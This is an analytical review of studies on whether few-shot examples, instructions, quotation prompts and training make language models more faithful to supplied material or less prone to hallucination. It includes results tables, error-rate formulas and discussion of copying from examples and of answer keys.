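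Ratings of feedback don't show whether graded examples reduce hallucination either. Students in Poličar and colleagues' course rated the feedback on 1,527 answers without knowing who had written it, and were generally about as satisfied with the models' feedback as with the assistants'. But students who got a question wrong may not notice errors in the feedback. Chen and Wan asked two physics instructors to rate 60 feedback messages, and almost all scored at least 3 out of 5, where 3 meant only minor changes were needed. Neither study compared feedback written with and without graded examples.

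People who cite these marking studies as evidence that examples reduce hallucination are using accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. Counting hallucinations directly would be fairly easy. Sheikhi Karizaki and colleagues' prompt already included an instruction to copy out the sentence in which the student expressed the idea. Software could check whether each copied sentence appears in the essay, and compare the number of misquotations when the prompt contains zero, two or three examples.

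## Instructions in place of examples

The redundancy view is most persuasive when a single sentence can replace the examples. In Lee and colleagues' marking experiment, an instruction to use only the answer key worked better than examples with swapped keys. A sentence is also quicker to write than a set of examples, and it can't introduce stray facts or patterns.

But prompt writers use instructions for at least three purposes, and the evidence for each is different.

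| Purpose | Sample | Where the answer should come from |
|---|---|---|
| Use the material | "Only listen to the context" | A passage in the prompt |
| Follow the examples | "Look at examples in the 'Examples' section" | The pattern of the examples |
| Quote or cite a source | "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia." | A named source, which may not be in the prompt |

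### Telling a model which source to use

A model that answers from the passage after an instruction to do so might have done the same without it. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, got around this by asking each question twice. The passage might state that Paris is in England. One prompt tells the model to listen only to the passage, and the other tells it to ignore the passage, so the right answers are "England" and "France". The model gets credit only if it gets both right:

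pair accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ cᵢmᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the model gives the passage's answer to question i when told to use the passage, and mᵢ is 1 if it gives the memorised answer when told to ignore the passage. Each is otherwise 0. A model that follows the passage regardless of the instruction scores 0.

In the Llama 3.1 8B family, adding examples to the prompt worked clearly better than giving the instruction alone, even on types of question that the examples didn't cover. Each example paired one of the two instructions with an answer that followed it, so the examples could show the model what the instruction meant. The improvement counts against the view that examples are redundant, at least for small models. Training on the task also raised the accuracy of three small models to between 85% and 95%.

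Minder and colleagues also found a direction in the internal activity of a single layer that controls whether the model relies on the passage or its memory. They located it in a model trained on the task, but changing the activity along it also controlled models of the same family that had not been trained on the task, even when the prompt didn't say which source to use. Researchers could measure whether counterfactual examples change activity along the same direction.

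The wording of an instruction can matter as much as its presence. Zhang, Shi and colleagues found GPT-4 adding memorised facts to the answers given in the passage, and they ran the same test on ChatGPT without examples. ChatGPT's memorisation ratio was 45.2% with a plain instruction and 16.4% with the opinion wording that Zhou and colleagues introduced.

### Pointing to examples that don't exist

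Prompts with examples often include a sentence telling the model to follow them. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners*, by Taveekitworachai, Abdullah and Thawonmas (2024), tests such a sentence without any examples. Each prompt began with an instruction to look at the "Examples" section and use the examples and information in it, but the prompt had no such section.

They tested six main models on eight sets of questions and compared the results with those from the same prompts without the instruction. The table shows six of the sets. The changes are relative, so a rise from 20% to 29% correct would appear as +45%.

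| Model | AQuA (maths) | GSM8K (maths) | StrategyQA (common sense) | WinoGrande (common sense) | RACE-h (reading) | TriviaQA (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | −2.7% | +11.3% | +11.0% | +10.1% | +3.6% | +7.0% |
| PaLM 2 for Chat | +5.3% | +2.3% | +1.7% | +7.0% | +0.7% | −0.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +33.9% | +15.2% | +3.1% | −1.8% | −1.2% | +1.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.5% | −1.5% | −17.4% | −24.1% | +0.4% | −0.9% |
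| Gemini Pro | +38.5% | +29.0% | −24.4% | −1.4% | +2.1% | −64.0% |
| Gemini Pro (chat) | +44.6% | +27.9% | −25.4% | −1.1% | +1.6% | −64.0% |

Scores rose in 30 of the 48 combinations of model and question set. The largest gains were in arithmetic. On the two sets of school reading tests, which supply a passage, the changes were small, between −1.8% and +3.6%.

Taveekitworachai and colleagues think that the models imagine suitable examples from memory. They suggest using the size of the gain as a rough measure of how much a model hallucinates. This measure is doubtful, because a model can get more answers right without inventing anything. The instruction may just have made some models write out more of their working. It rarely helped when the prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning, which fits this explanation. But PaLM 2 often replied with a single letter and still improved, so longer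 working can't explain every gain.

The large losses probably have a different cause. Taveekitworachai and colleagues attribute Gemini Pro's collapse on TriviaQA to refusals stating that there were no examples. The test counted these replies as errors, although a user would probably want to know that the examples were missing.

These models date from 2023, and newer ones may react differently. Still, the results make it harder to interpret any experiment that adds examples together with a sentence such as "follow the examples below". Some of the gain may come from the sentence, and a run with the sentence but no examples would show how much. Leaving the examples section empty is also a risk in software that fills in prompts automatically, because one model may answer as if nothing were missing while another refuses.

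### Asking for quotations

Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, tried to reduce false statements by telling models to answer from Wikipedia. They supplied no Wikipedia text. The idea was that a model has memorised much of Wikipedia in training and that a mention of the source would lead it to repeat more of that text. They measured quotation with a score they call QUIP:

QUIP = (number of 25-character strings in the answer that occur in Wikipedia) / (number of 25-character strings in the answer)

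The sample instruction in the table above worked best. On Natural Questions, it raised ChatGPT's score from 32.8% to 37.0%. An instruction to use information from Reddit lowered the score to 26.5%, so the model was responding to the named source and not just to a longer prompt. Accuracy changed little, rising from 32.9% to 33.9% on Natural Questions and falling from 77.8% to 76.6% on TriviaQA. Smaller models didn't quote more when told to.

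To test whether quotation is linked to hallucination, Weller and colleagues checked 50 answers in each of four bands of the score. They found false statements in 20% of answers with scores below 25%, 22% of those between 25% and 50%, 12% of those between 50% and 75%, and 6% of those above 75%. Answers with more quotation were more often true, but ChatGPT's average score was between 25% and 50% both with and without the instruction, so the instruction probably had little effect on false statements.

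In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) found that training had a much larger effect than the instruction. On Natural Questions, the instruction raised the quotation score of Llama-2-7B-chat only from 34.9% to 36.2%. They then had the model write several answers to each question, ranked them by how much they quoted, and trained it to prefer the higher-ranked ones. This raised the score to 54.5%, with answers of about the same length. When asked who had won the most awards for most valuable player in American basketball, the original model named LeBron James, with four, while the trained model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with six.

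An instruction to quote a source that is not in the prompt tells the model to use its memory rather than supplied material, and the model can misquote. When the source is in the prompt, the model can quote from it. Long and colleagues' Copy-Paste prompts, which request such quotations, made answers more faithful without any examples.

### Models trained to reason

Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, and their developers train them to do so by rewarding correct results. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's report on one of these models, states that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance", a remark that has been widely repeated. The report advises users to describe the problem directly, specify the output format and leave out examples. It gives no figures with the remark. Its results table includes a three-example score on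 DROP, a reading comprehension test, but no score without examples to compare it with.

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison of five smaller reasoning models with and without worked examples. For each problem, they supplied the most similar worked solutions from a large collection. Every model did worse with the examples. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On a set of hard science questions, three examples lowered it by 4% to 8%.

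They blame two tendencies: models copy steps from a problem that only looks similar, and they fail to work out which part of the method carries over. In one case, the example listed adjacent pairs because its rule forbade them. The new problem forbade only choosing three consecutive chairs, but the model forbade all adjacent pairs. Another case is less convincing. The model supposedly copied the claim that two groups of the digits 1 to 8 must each add up to 18, but this is also true in the new problem.

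Their remedy turns the example into an instruction. The model first compares the example with the new problem, then writes down which techniques should transfer, and finally solves the problem with this advice but without the example's worked reasoning. GPT-4.1's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 48.0% with this method and 34.0% when it answered directly. The method also gives the model extra steps to think about the problem, so the written advice may not account for all of the improvement.

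Better examples don't seem to help much. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, even worked solutions written by stronger models gave little or no gain over a prompt with no examples.

An explicit instruction doesn't protect a model from unhelpful examples either. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to label film reviews as positive or negative and gave them 32 labelled reviews. They then rewrote some of these with a negation, such as "I can't say" that a film is wonderful, and changed the labels to match. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the level with no examples. They attribute the drop to the models treating reversal as part of the rule. They tested several models, including recent ones from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, and the effect was strongest in smaller models.

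According to Wang, Liang and colleagues, OpenAI also recommends against using "CoT prompts", which ask for or demonstrate step-by-step reasoning, with its o-series reasoning models. This advice is narrower than DeepSeek's, because an example can show an answer without any reasoning. OpenAI's current general guide still lists examples among the parts of a prompt.

Most of these tests concern problem-solving, where the model has no passage to follow. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer strictly from a passage. It paired each question with two versions of a passage, one that contained the answer and one with the key information changed so that it didn't. A faithful model should answer from the first and abstain on the second. The table shows averages over four sets of questions.

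| Model | Reasoning | Answered without support (%) | Abstained despite support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Off | 33.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | On | 56.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Off | 32.1 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | On | 17.3 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Off | 27.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | On | 56.6 | 2.1 |

Reasoning increased unsupported answers in 10 of the 12 models tested with and without it. The best of all 39 models, Qwen3.5 9B with reasoning on, made the right choice on both passages for only 74.7% of questions. Setiawan's smaller models rarely answered when the answer was missing, but Setiawan's test required an explicit choice and used passages from a search. A passage that still looks relevant after the answer has been removed is probably a harder test.

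So current open models still make many errors that better prompting might prevent. But the results don't show whether examples would prevent them, or whether a reasoning model would copy from the examples instead.

### Training a model to follow the passage

Developers can also train a model to be faithful to the supplied text, so that the prompt needs neither examples nor a carefully worded instruction. Zhang, Shi and colleagues did this with altered passages from Natural Questions. They rewarded the model when its reply contained the passage's answer and not the memorised one, and penalised it when the memorised answer appeared or when neither did. They did not show it any example replies during this training. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model on correct answers.

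The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b-chat. The last column is its score on school mathematics, a check for side effects.

| Method | Gives the passage's answer (%) | Memorisation ratio (%) | School mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 46.0 | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| Opinion wording | 62.2 | 24.5 | 21.7 |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 92.4 | 1.2 | 14.1 |
| Training by reward | 94.9 | 0.7 | 17.1 |

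The ratio of 0.7% is lower than any that Zhou and colleagues reached with counterfactual examples, though on a different model. But the test passages were altered in the same way as the training passages. On multiple-choice questions with more natural false evidence, based on StrategyQA, the trained model chose the answer the evidence supported 64.9% of the time, compared with 73.5% and 75.1% for the two prompts without training.

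The reward also penalised replies that gave the passage's answer and then corrected it, so the ratio may have fallen partly because the model stopped adding corrections. Because the reward penalised any reply that gave neither answer, the training gave the model no reason to abstain.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues found that training on more answerable cases led models to give more unsupported answers, while training on more unanswerable cases made them refuse too often. When the two kinds of case came from different datasets, models could learn to recognise the dataset instead of checking whether the passage contained the answer. The same problem could arise in a prompt, for instance if all the examples that end in "I don't know" are about one subject.

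Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make it less faithful to the supplied text. In *GRACE* (2026), such training raised the task score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but lowered one measure of how well the text supported its reasoning from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for reasoning steps that the text supported improved both scores.

### What is hard to put into words

A defender of examples can reply that some rules are easier to show than to state. For example, a teacher may recognise an answer that deserves half marks without being able to state the exact criteria.

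*Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (Huang and Wang, 2025) provides some evidence for this from the model whose developers advise against examples. The models sorted Amazon reviews into five levels, from "Strongly Negative" to "Strongly Positive", following an instruction that named the levels but didn't define them. The table shows the percentage of reviews that each model labelled correctly with different numbers of examples.

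| Model | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 91.3 | 86.6 | 82.6 |
| GPT-4o | 71.3 | 68.8 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 81.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 did better with any number of examples than with none, so examples don't always degrade its performance. This result probably differs from the mathematics results because a labelled review shows where people draw the line between "Positive" and "Strongly Positive", which a model can't work out by reasoning harder. However, five examples, a typical number in practice, made GPT-4o slightly worse. Huang and Wang also used only one random set of examples for each number, so the peak at 30 examples may be partly due to chance.

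The experiment shows that the names of the levels don't convey the boundary, but Huang and Wang didn't test whether a written definition could. In marking, Chen and Wan's written explanations worked well without graded examples, but writing the best ones depended on reading the model's mistakes first. A teacher can supply a graded answer without working out the rule behind it. A fair test would compare 30 labelled reviews with a paragraph of guidance written by someone who had read the same 30.

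Developers can also train an instruction instead of writing it in words. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained 20 artificial tokens, which are lists of numbers instead of words, and placed them before the prompt with signals about whether the passage was relevant and consistent with the facts. Misleading passages then overrode the model's knowledge 29.3 percentage points less often than with ordinary prompting. The researchers were trying to teach the model when to trust a passage, which is harder to state in a sentence than "use only the answer key".

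## When relying on the supplied material adds errors

A model that follows the supplied passage more closely also repeats more of its mistakes. In May 2024, Google's search engine advised people to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Pham and Tran (2026) note in *Don't Pick a Winner* that both answers were faithful to the pages the search had found, a forum joke and a satirical article. The answers count as hallucinations only if the term covers any false answer, and by that definition, relying more on the supplied material can make hallucination more common.

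### The break-even point

Suppose the material and the model's memory disagree, and exactly one of them is right. Let r be the chance that the model follows the material, and let q be the share of these conflicts in which the material is right. The model makes an error if it follows wrong material, which happens with probability r(1 − q), or if it sticks to a wrong memory, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. Therefore

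error rate = r(1 − q) + (1 − r)q = q + r(1 − 2q)

| Share of conflicts in which the material is right | Error rate at r = 0.6 | Error rate at r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9 | 42% | 14% |
| q = 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| q = 0.3 | 54% | 68% |

More reliance reduces errors when q is above 0.5 and adds errors when it is below. At exactly 0.5 it makes no difference.

The value of q is above the break-even point of 0.5 exactly when the material is right more often than memory overall, because questions on which both are right or both are wrong count equally for each. Even good material can therefore add errors if the model's memory is better. Suppose the passages are right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent of those in the model's memory. If the model's memory is right half the time, q is 0.95. If it is right 97% of the time, q is only 0.37, and following the same passages more closely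 would add errors.

The formula assumes that the model is equally likely to follow right and wrong material. If it follows right material with probability r₁ and wrong material with probability r₀, the error rate is q(1 − r₁) + (1 − q)r₀. Examples that raise these by Δr₁ and Δr₀ then reduce errors only if

q > Δr₀ / (Δr₀ + Δr₁)

This condition can be much harder to meet. Kortukov and colleagues found that models rarely kept a wrong memorised answer when a real document contained the right one, so examples may raise r₁ only slightly. If examples raised r₁ by 2 percentage points and r₀ by 10, they would help only if the material were right in more than 83% of conflicts.

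Some current models already follow short, plain statements almost every time. Jeripity Venkata put a single false sentence before each of 450 questions. GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1%, so examples could hardly increase these rates. The rates fell to 84.0% and 85.1% when the models had first given their own answer. Telling models to use their own knowledge lowered the rate more, and five models then followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time.

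In the version where models answered first, they also followed the false sentence less often when the subject was famous. Llama 4 Maverick followed it in 84.6% of cases for the least-known subjects and 53.8% for the best-known. This is sensible, since memory is usually more reliable for famous subjects. Examples that made a model follow the material regardless of the subject would remove this tendency.

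### Right, missing and wrong material

Pham and Tran tested the effect of wrong material by keeping each question fixed and changing only what the model could read. Their benchmark, GRACE, is unrelated to the training method of the same name. Each question comes with four versions of a set of short facts from Wikidata, a public database. One version contains the right answer, one lacks a fact needed to reach it, one replaces it with a wrong answer, and one contains both the right and the wrong answer.

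A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, on 675 questions for which the supplied material was either entirely right or entirely wrong. The plain prompt allowed the model to use its own knowledge and warned it against blindly following either that knowledge or the supplied material.

| Method | Qwen3.5 35B, right material | Qwen3.5 35B, wrong material | Llama 3.1 8B, right material | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong material |
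|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 70.5 | −63.9 | 55.7 | −19.1 |
| Two worked examples with explanations (InstructRAG) | 64.0 | −58.7 | 60.7 | −46.4 |
| Amplifying the material (AdaCAD) | – | – | 66.8 | −61.5 |
| Starting from memory (Astute RAG) | 40.1 | −8.4 | 21.5 | −8.9 |
| Pham and Tran's system | 64.3 | 17.9 | 57.6 | −4.1 |

With the plain prompt, Qwen did well when the material was right and very badly when it was wrong. It scored 37.3 when the necessary fact was missing, so a false fact did far more damage than a missing one. This fits Setiawan's finding that models abstain much more readily when a passage lacks the answer than when it contains a false one.

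The second row is the closest this experiment comes to testing examples. With examples, Llama's score rose by 5.0 points on right material and fell by 27.3 on wrong material. By the same reasoning as before, examples would raise its overall score only if the material was right more than about 85% of the time. Qwen's scores changed less and in the opposite direction, falling on right material and rising slightly on wrong material. InstructRAG also asks the model to explain its answer, so these differences may not be due to the examples alone.

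Pham and Tran use results like these to argue against deciding in advance which source to trust. If f is the share of questions with right material, any fixed method has an expected score of

S(f) = f × S(right) + (1 − f) × S(wrong)

This is a straight line. For Qwen, the lines for the plain prompt and Astute RAG cross at about f = 0.65. Below that share, Astute RAG, which starts from memory, scores higher, and above it the plain prompt does. Someone who knew f could always choose the better method. Unless one method is best at every f, a method that ignores f can at best match that person's score at some values and must fall short at others.

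AdaCAD adjusts how much a model relies on the supplied material case by case. It compares the model's predictions with and without the material, and amplifies the material's influence more when the predictions differ more. But a large difference doesn't show whether the material or the model's memory is wrong. When the material was wrong, AdaCAD gave the amplification nearly the same average weight whether Llama's own answer was right (0.345) or wrong (0.343). On the 267 questions where Llama's own answer was right and the material was wrong, Llama answered wrongly 19.9% of the time with the plain prompt and 69.7% with AdaCAD. Most of the additional errors were on questions where Llama had abstained with the plain prompt.

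Pham and Tran's own system has the model write down what it knows about the question as short notes. It does this six times, because a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses. Small trained programs estimate how likely each note and each possible answer is to be right. The user then states how often the material is right, and the system adjusts the odds of any answer taken from it:

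new odds = old odds × [f / (1 − f)] / [f₀ / (1 − f₀)]

Here f₀ is the share of right material in the system's training data, which was 0.25. If the user states that f is 0.75, the odds increase ninefold, which raises an answer's chance of being right from 30% to 79%. The system gives its most probable answer if that answer's chance of being right is above 50%, and otherwise abstains. 50% is the right threshold for this scoring because an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average.

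The notes made a large difference when the material was wrong. Among questions that Qwen could answer from memory, it answered 8.2% correctly with the plain prompt and 67.0% with the full system. When half the material was right, the system beat the best existing method by 21.3 points with Qwen and 4.4 with Llama. The advantage nearly disappeared when almost all the material was right.

Pham and Tran gave the system the true value of f, which favours it in these comparisons, since a teacher or a company usually has to guess how often its documents are wrong. The system also needs a model with useful knowledge. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's memory was wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 and the plain prompt scored 11.4. So the results are stronger evidence against a fixed rule than for this particular replacement.

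### Material that agrees with memory

*When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* tested nine models from 2024 while avoiding conflicts between the supplied text and the models' memory. Each model received between 2 and 50 short factual sentences from a Wikipedia article and was asked to use them to describe the article's subject. Given four sentences about the Boeing 717, for example, GPT-4o repeated them and added that the aircraft can carry up to 117 passengers.

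On average, 56% of the statements in an answer came from the material when the prompt had 10 sentences, and 67% when it had 30 or more. The researchers checked the statements the model added against Wikipedia and found that fewer were false when the prompt contained more material. Most of this decline occurred by about 10 sentences. The researchers plotted the decline but didn't give its overall size, so it can't be compared with the effect of examples.

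The error formula doesn't explain the improvement, because it covers only conflicts. The models may have recalled less, which could explain part of it. But the score measures how accurate the added statements were, so those that remained must also have been more reliable. Perhaps the supplied sentences led the models to recall related facts they had learned well. The score could count a true statement as false if Wikipedia doesn't mention it.

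Correct material can also help a model reject a mistake elsewhere in the prompt. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) tested models on documents that change over time, and some of its questions contained a false value. Without a document, the models accepted the false value 65% of the time and gave the correct one 14% of the time. With the correct document in the prompt, they gave the correct value 66% of the time. When software had to find the document, they did so 50% of the time.

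Even with the correct document in the prompt, 29.2% of answers to a matched set of questions remained wrong across nine models in the same study. The models apparently failed to interpret or apply the information they had, and relying more on the document wouldn't necessarily fix that.

### Copying from the examples

Each example adds its own names, numbers and answers to the prompt, and a model can mistakenly use these for the new case. The error formula doesn't include this error because it comes from neither the new case's material nor the model's memory.

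*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) defines a copying error as a wrong answer that matches the answer to one of the examples. One of the paper's tasks is to count the vowels in a word. If the examples have the answers 2 and 1, the model makes a copying error when it answers 2 for "Florida" instead of 3.

By this definition, copying accounted for most of the errors of three small models on three other tasks, such as turning a noun into its plural. A chance match is much less likely with plurals, where the model would have to give the plural of a different noun, than with vowel counts, which have few plausible answers. The researchers identified the parts of the network that contributed most to copying in the vowel task. Switching these off improved performance on a range of other tasks, which is good evidence that copying helped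 cause the errors.

The three models had at most 1.3 billion parameters and are now several years old, so the rate is weak evidence about current models. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (2026) provides later but less direct evidence. It reports that models sometimes answered from earlier prompts during manual testing, especially when the medical notes were similar. The researchers didn't count how often this happened, and the content came from earlier notes in the session rather than from worked examples. They added instructions to keep the cases separate.

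*Z-ICL* (2022) found that when one of the examples was identical to the new input, the model usually copied that example's label, even if it was wrong. A marking model that copies the mark of a similar graded answer would repeat any mistake the human marker had made.

Copying can be far more common when the prompt contains a model answer to the same task. In *IdeaAnchor* (2026), a model wrote research proposals with access to reference content that it was supposed to learn from without quoting. With no safeguards, all of its outputs quoted or referred to that content. Reducing the content to single keywords stopped all copying, but the proposals then did much worse on the marking criteria. The reference content was closer to an answer key than to an example from another case, so the 100% figure doesn't show how often models copy from ordinary examples.

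An automatic faithfulness check may miss content copied from the examples. If the checker compares an answer with the whole prompt, a name taken from an example will appear supported, so it should compare the answer only with the material for the new case. Researchers could test for copying directly by putting an unusual invented name in each example and counting how often those names appear in the answers. This test would be especially useful for counterfactual examples, which contain false facts by design.

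### One correct answer treated as the only one

Even an accurate answer key can cause errors if it omits other correct answers, as the harsh marks in the physics experiment suggested. The value of q depends on whether the key leads to the right mark.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues saw this problem while developing software that writes rubrics (*Rubricon*, 2026). They tried having one model list an answer's flaws by comparing it with an expert's correct answer. Another model then turned any flaws that the rubric didn't cover into new criteria. These criteria tended to make details and choices in the expert's answer into requirements. The researchers warn that such criteria could penalise valid alternatives, but they don't report how often this happened.

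Tkachenko and colleagues also worked with HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by doctors. The human-written answers supplied with the questions didn't score highly under those rubrics, so the team treated them only as sample answers. This is a further reason for caution, because even an expert's answer may not cover everything that deserves credit.

They also tried adding expert rubrics from other tasks as examples of good rubrics, and saw no improvement. They suggest that the tasks' requirements differed too much, and that their detailed instructions may have left little for the examples to add. The second explanation is the redundancy view, although these examples were meant to improve how rubrics were written, not how they were used.

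As with the physics keys, a rubric that lists acceptable alternatives might reduce the problem. Including several graded answers that earn full marks in different ways could also help, but answers that resemble the key might make the marking narrower.

### When fidelity is the goal

A defender of reliance can object that errors copied from the supplied material should not count against the model. In contract review, the task is to report what the contract states. If it gives a customer 90 days to pay and the model remembers 30 days as the usual term, the right answer is 90. Similarly, an exam board may want every marker to apply the same key, and to correct any mistakes in the key centrally. On this view, whoever wrote the document is responsible for its errors, and a model that repeats them has not hallucinated.

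This is the faithfulness sense of "hallucination", which *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) also distinguishes from factual error. If only faithfulness counts, the error rate in a conflict is 1 − r, so raising r from 0.6 to 0.95 reduces it from 40% to 5%, whatever the value of q.

The objection is persuasive for contracts, because the contract itself determines what the parties agreed to. It may contain false statements about the law or the outside world, but the reviewer's first job is to report them accurately. A physics answer key, however, is someone's attempt to state the correct answer. If the key is wrong, a model that follows it faithfully will take the mark from a student who calculated the force correctly, even though the mistake was in the key.

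A model can sometimes satisfy both aims by reporting what the document states and separately noting a possible error. Pham and Tran built their system to give the supplied information first and the model's own belief second. In one part of their benchmark, when the supplied material was wrong, the model's notes identified the planted fact as wrong in 78.4% of cases and gave the correct value in 37.3%. A model can therefore help find suspicious entries in an answer key even when it can't be trusted to correct them.

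Such warnings are better used to alert a human reviewer than to trigger an automatic rule. Setiawan tested a rule that made small models abstain when their answer from the passages conflicted with a confident answer from memory. The rule reduced the share of misleading questions they answered from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. Neither a rule nor a warning like this can catch a mistake that appears in both the document and the model's memory.
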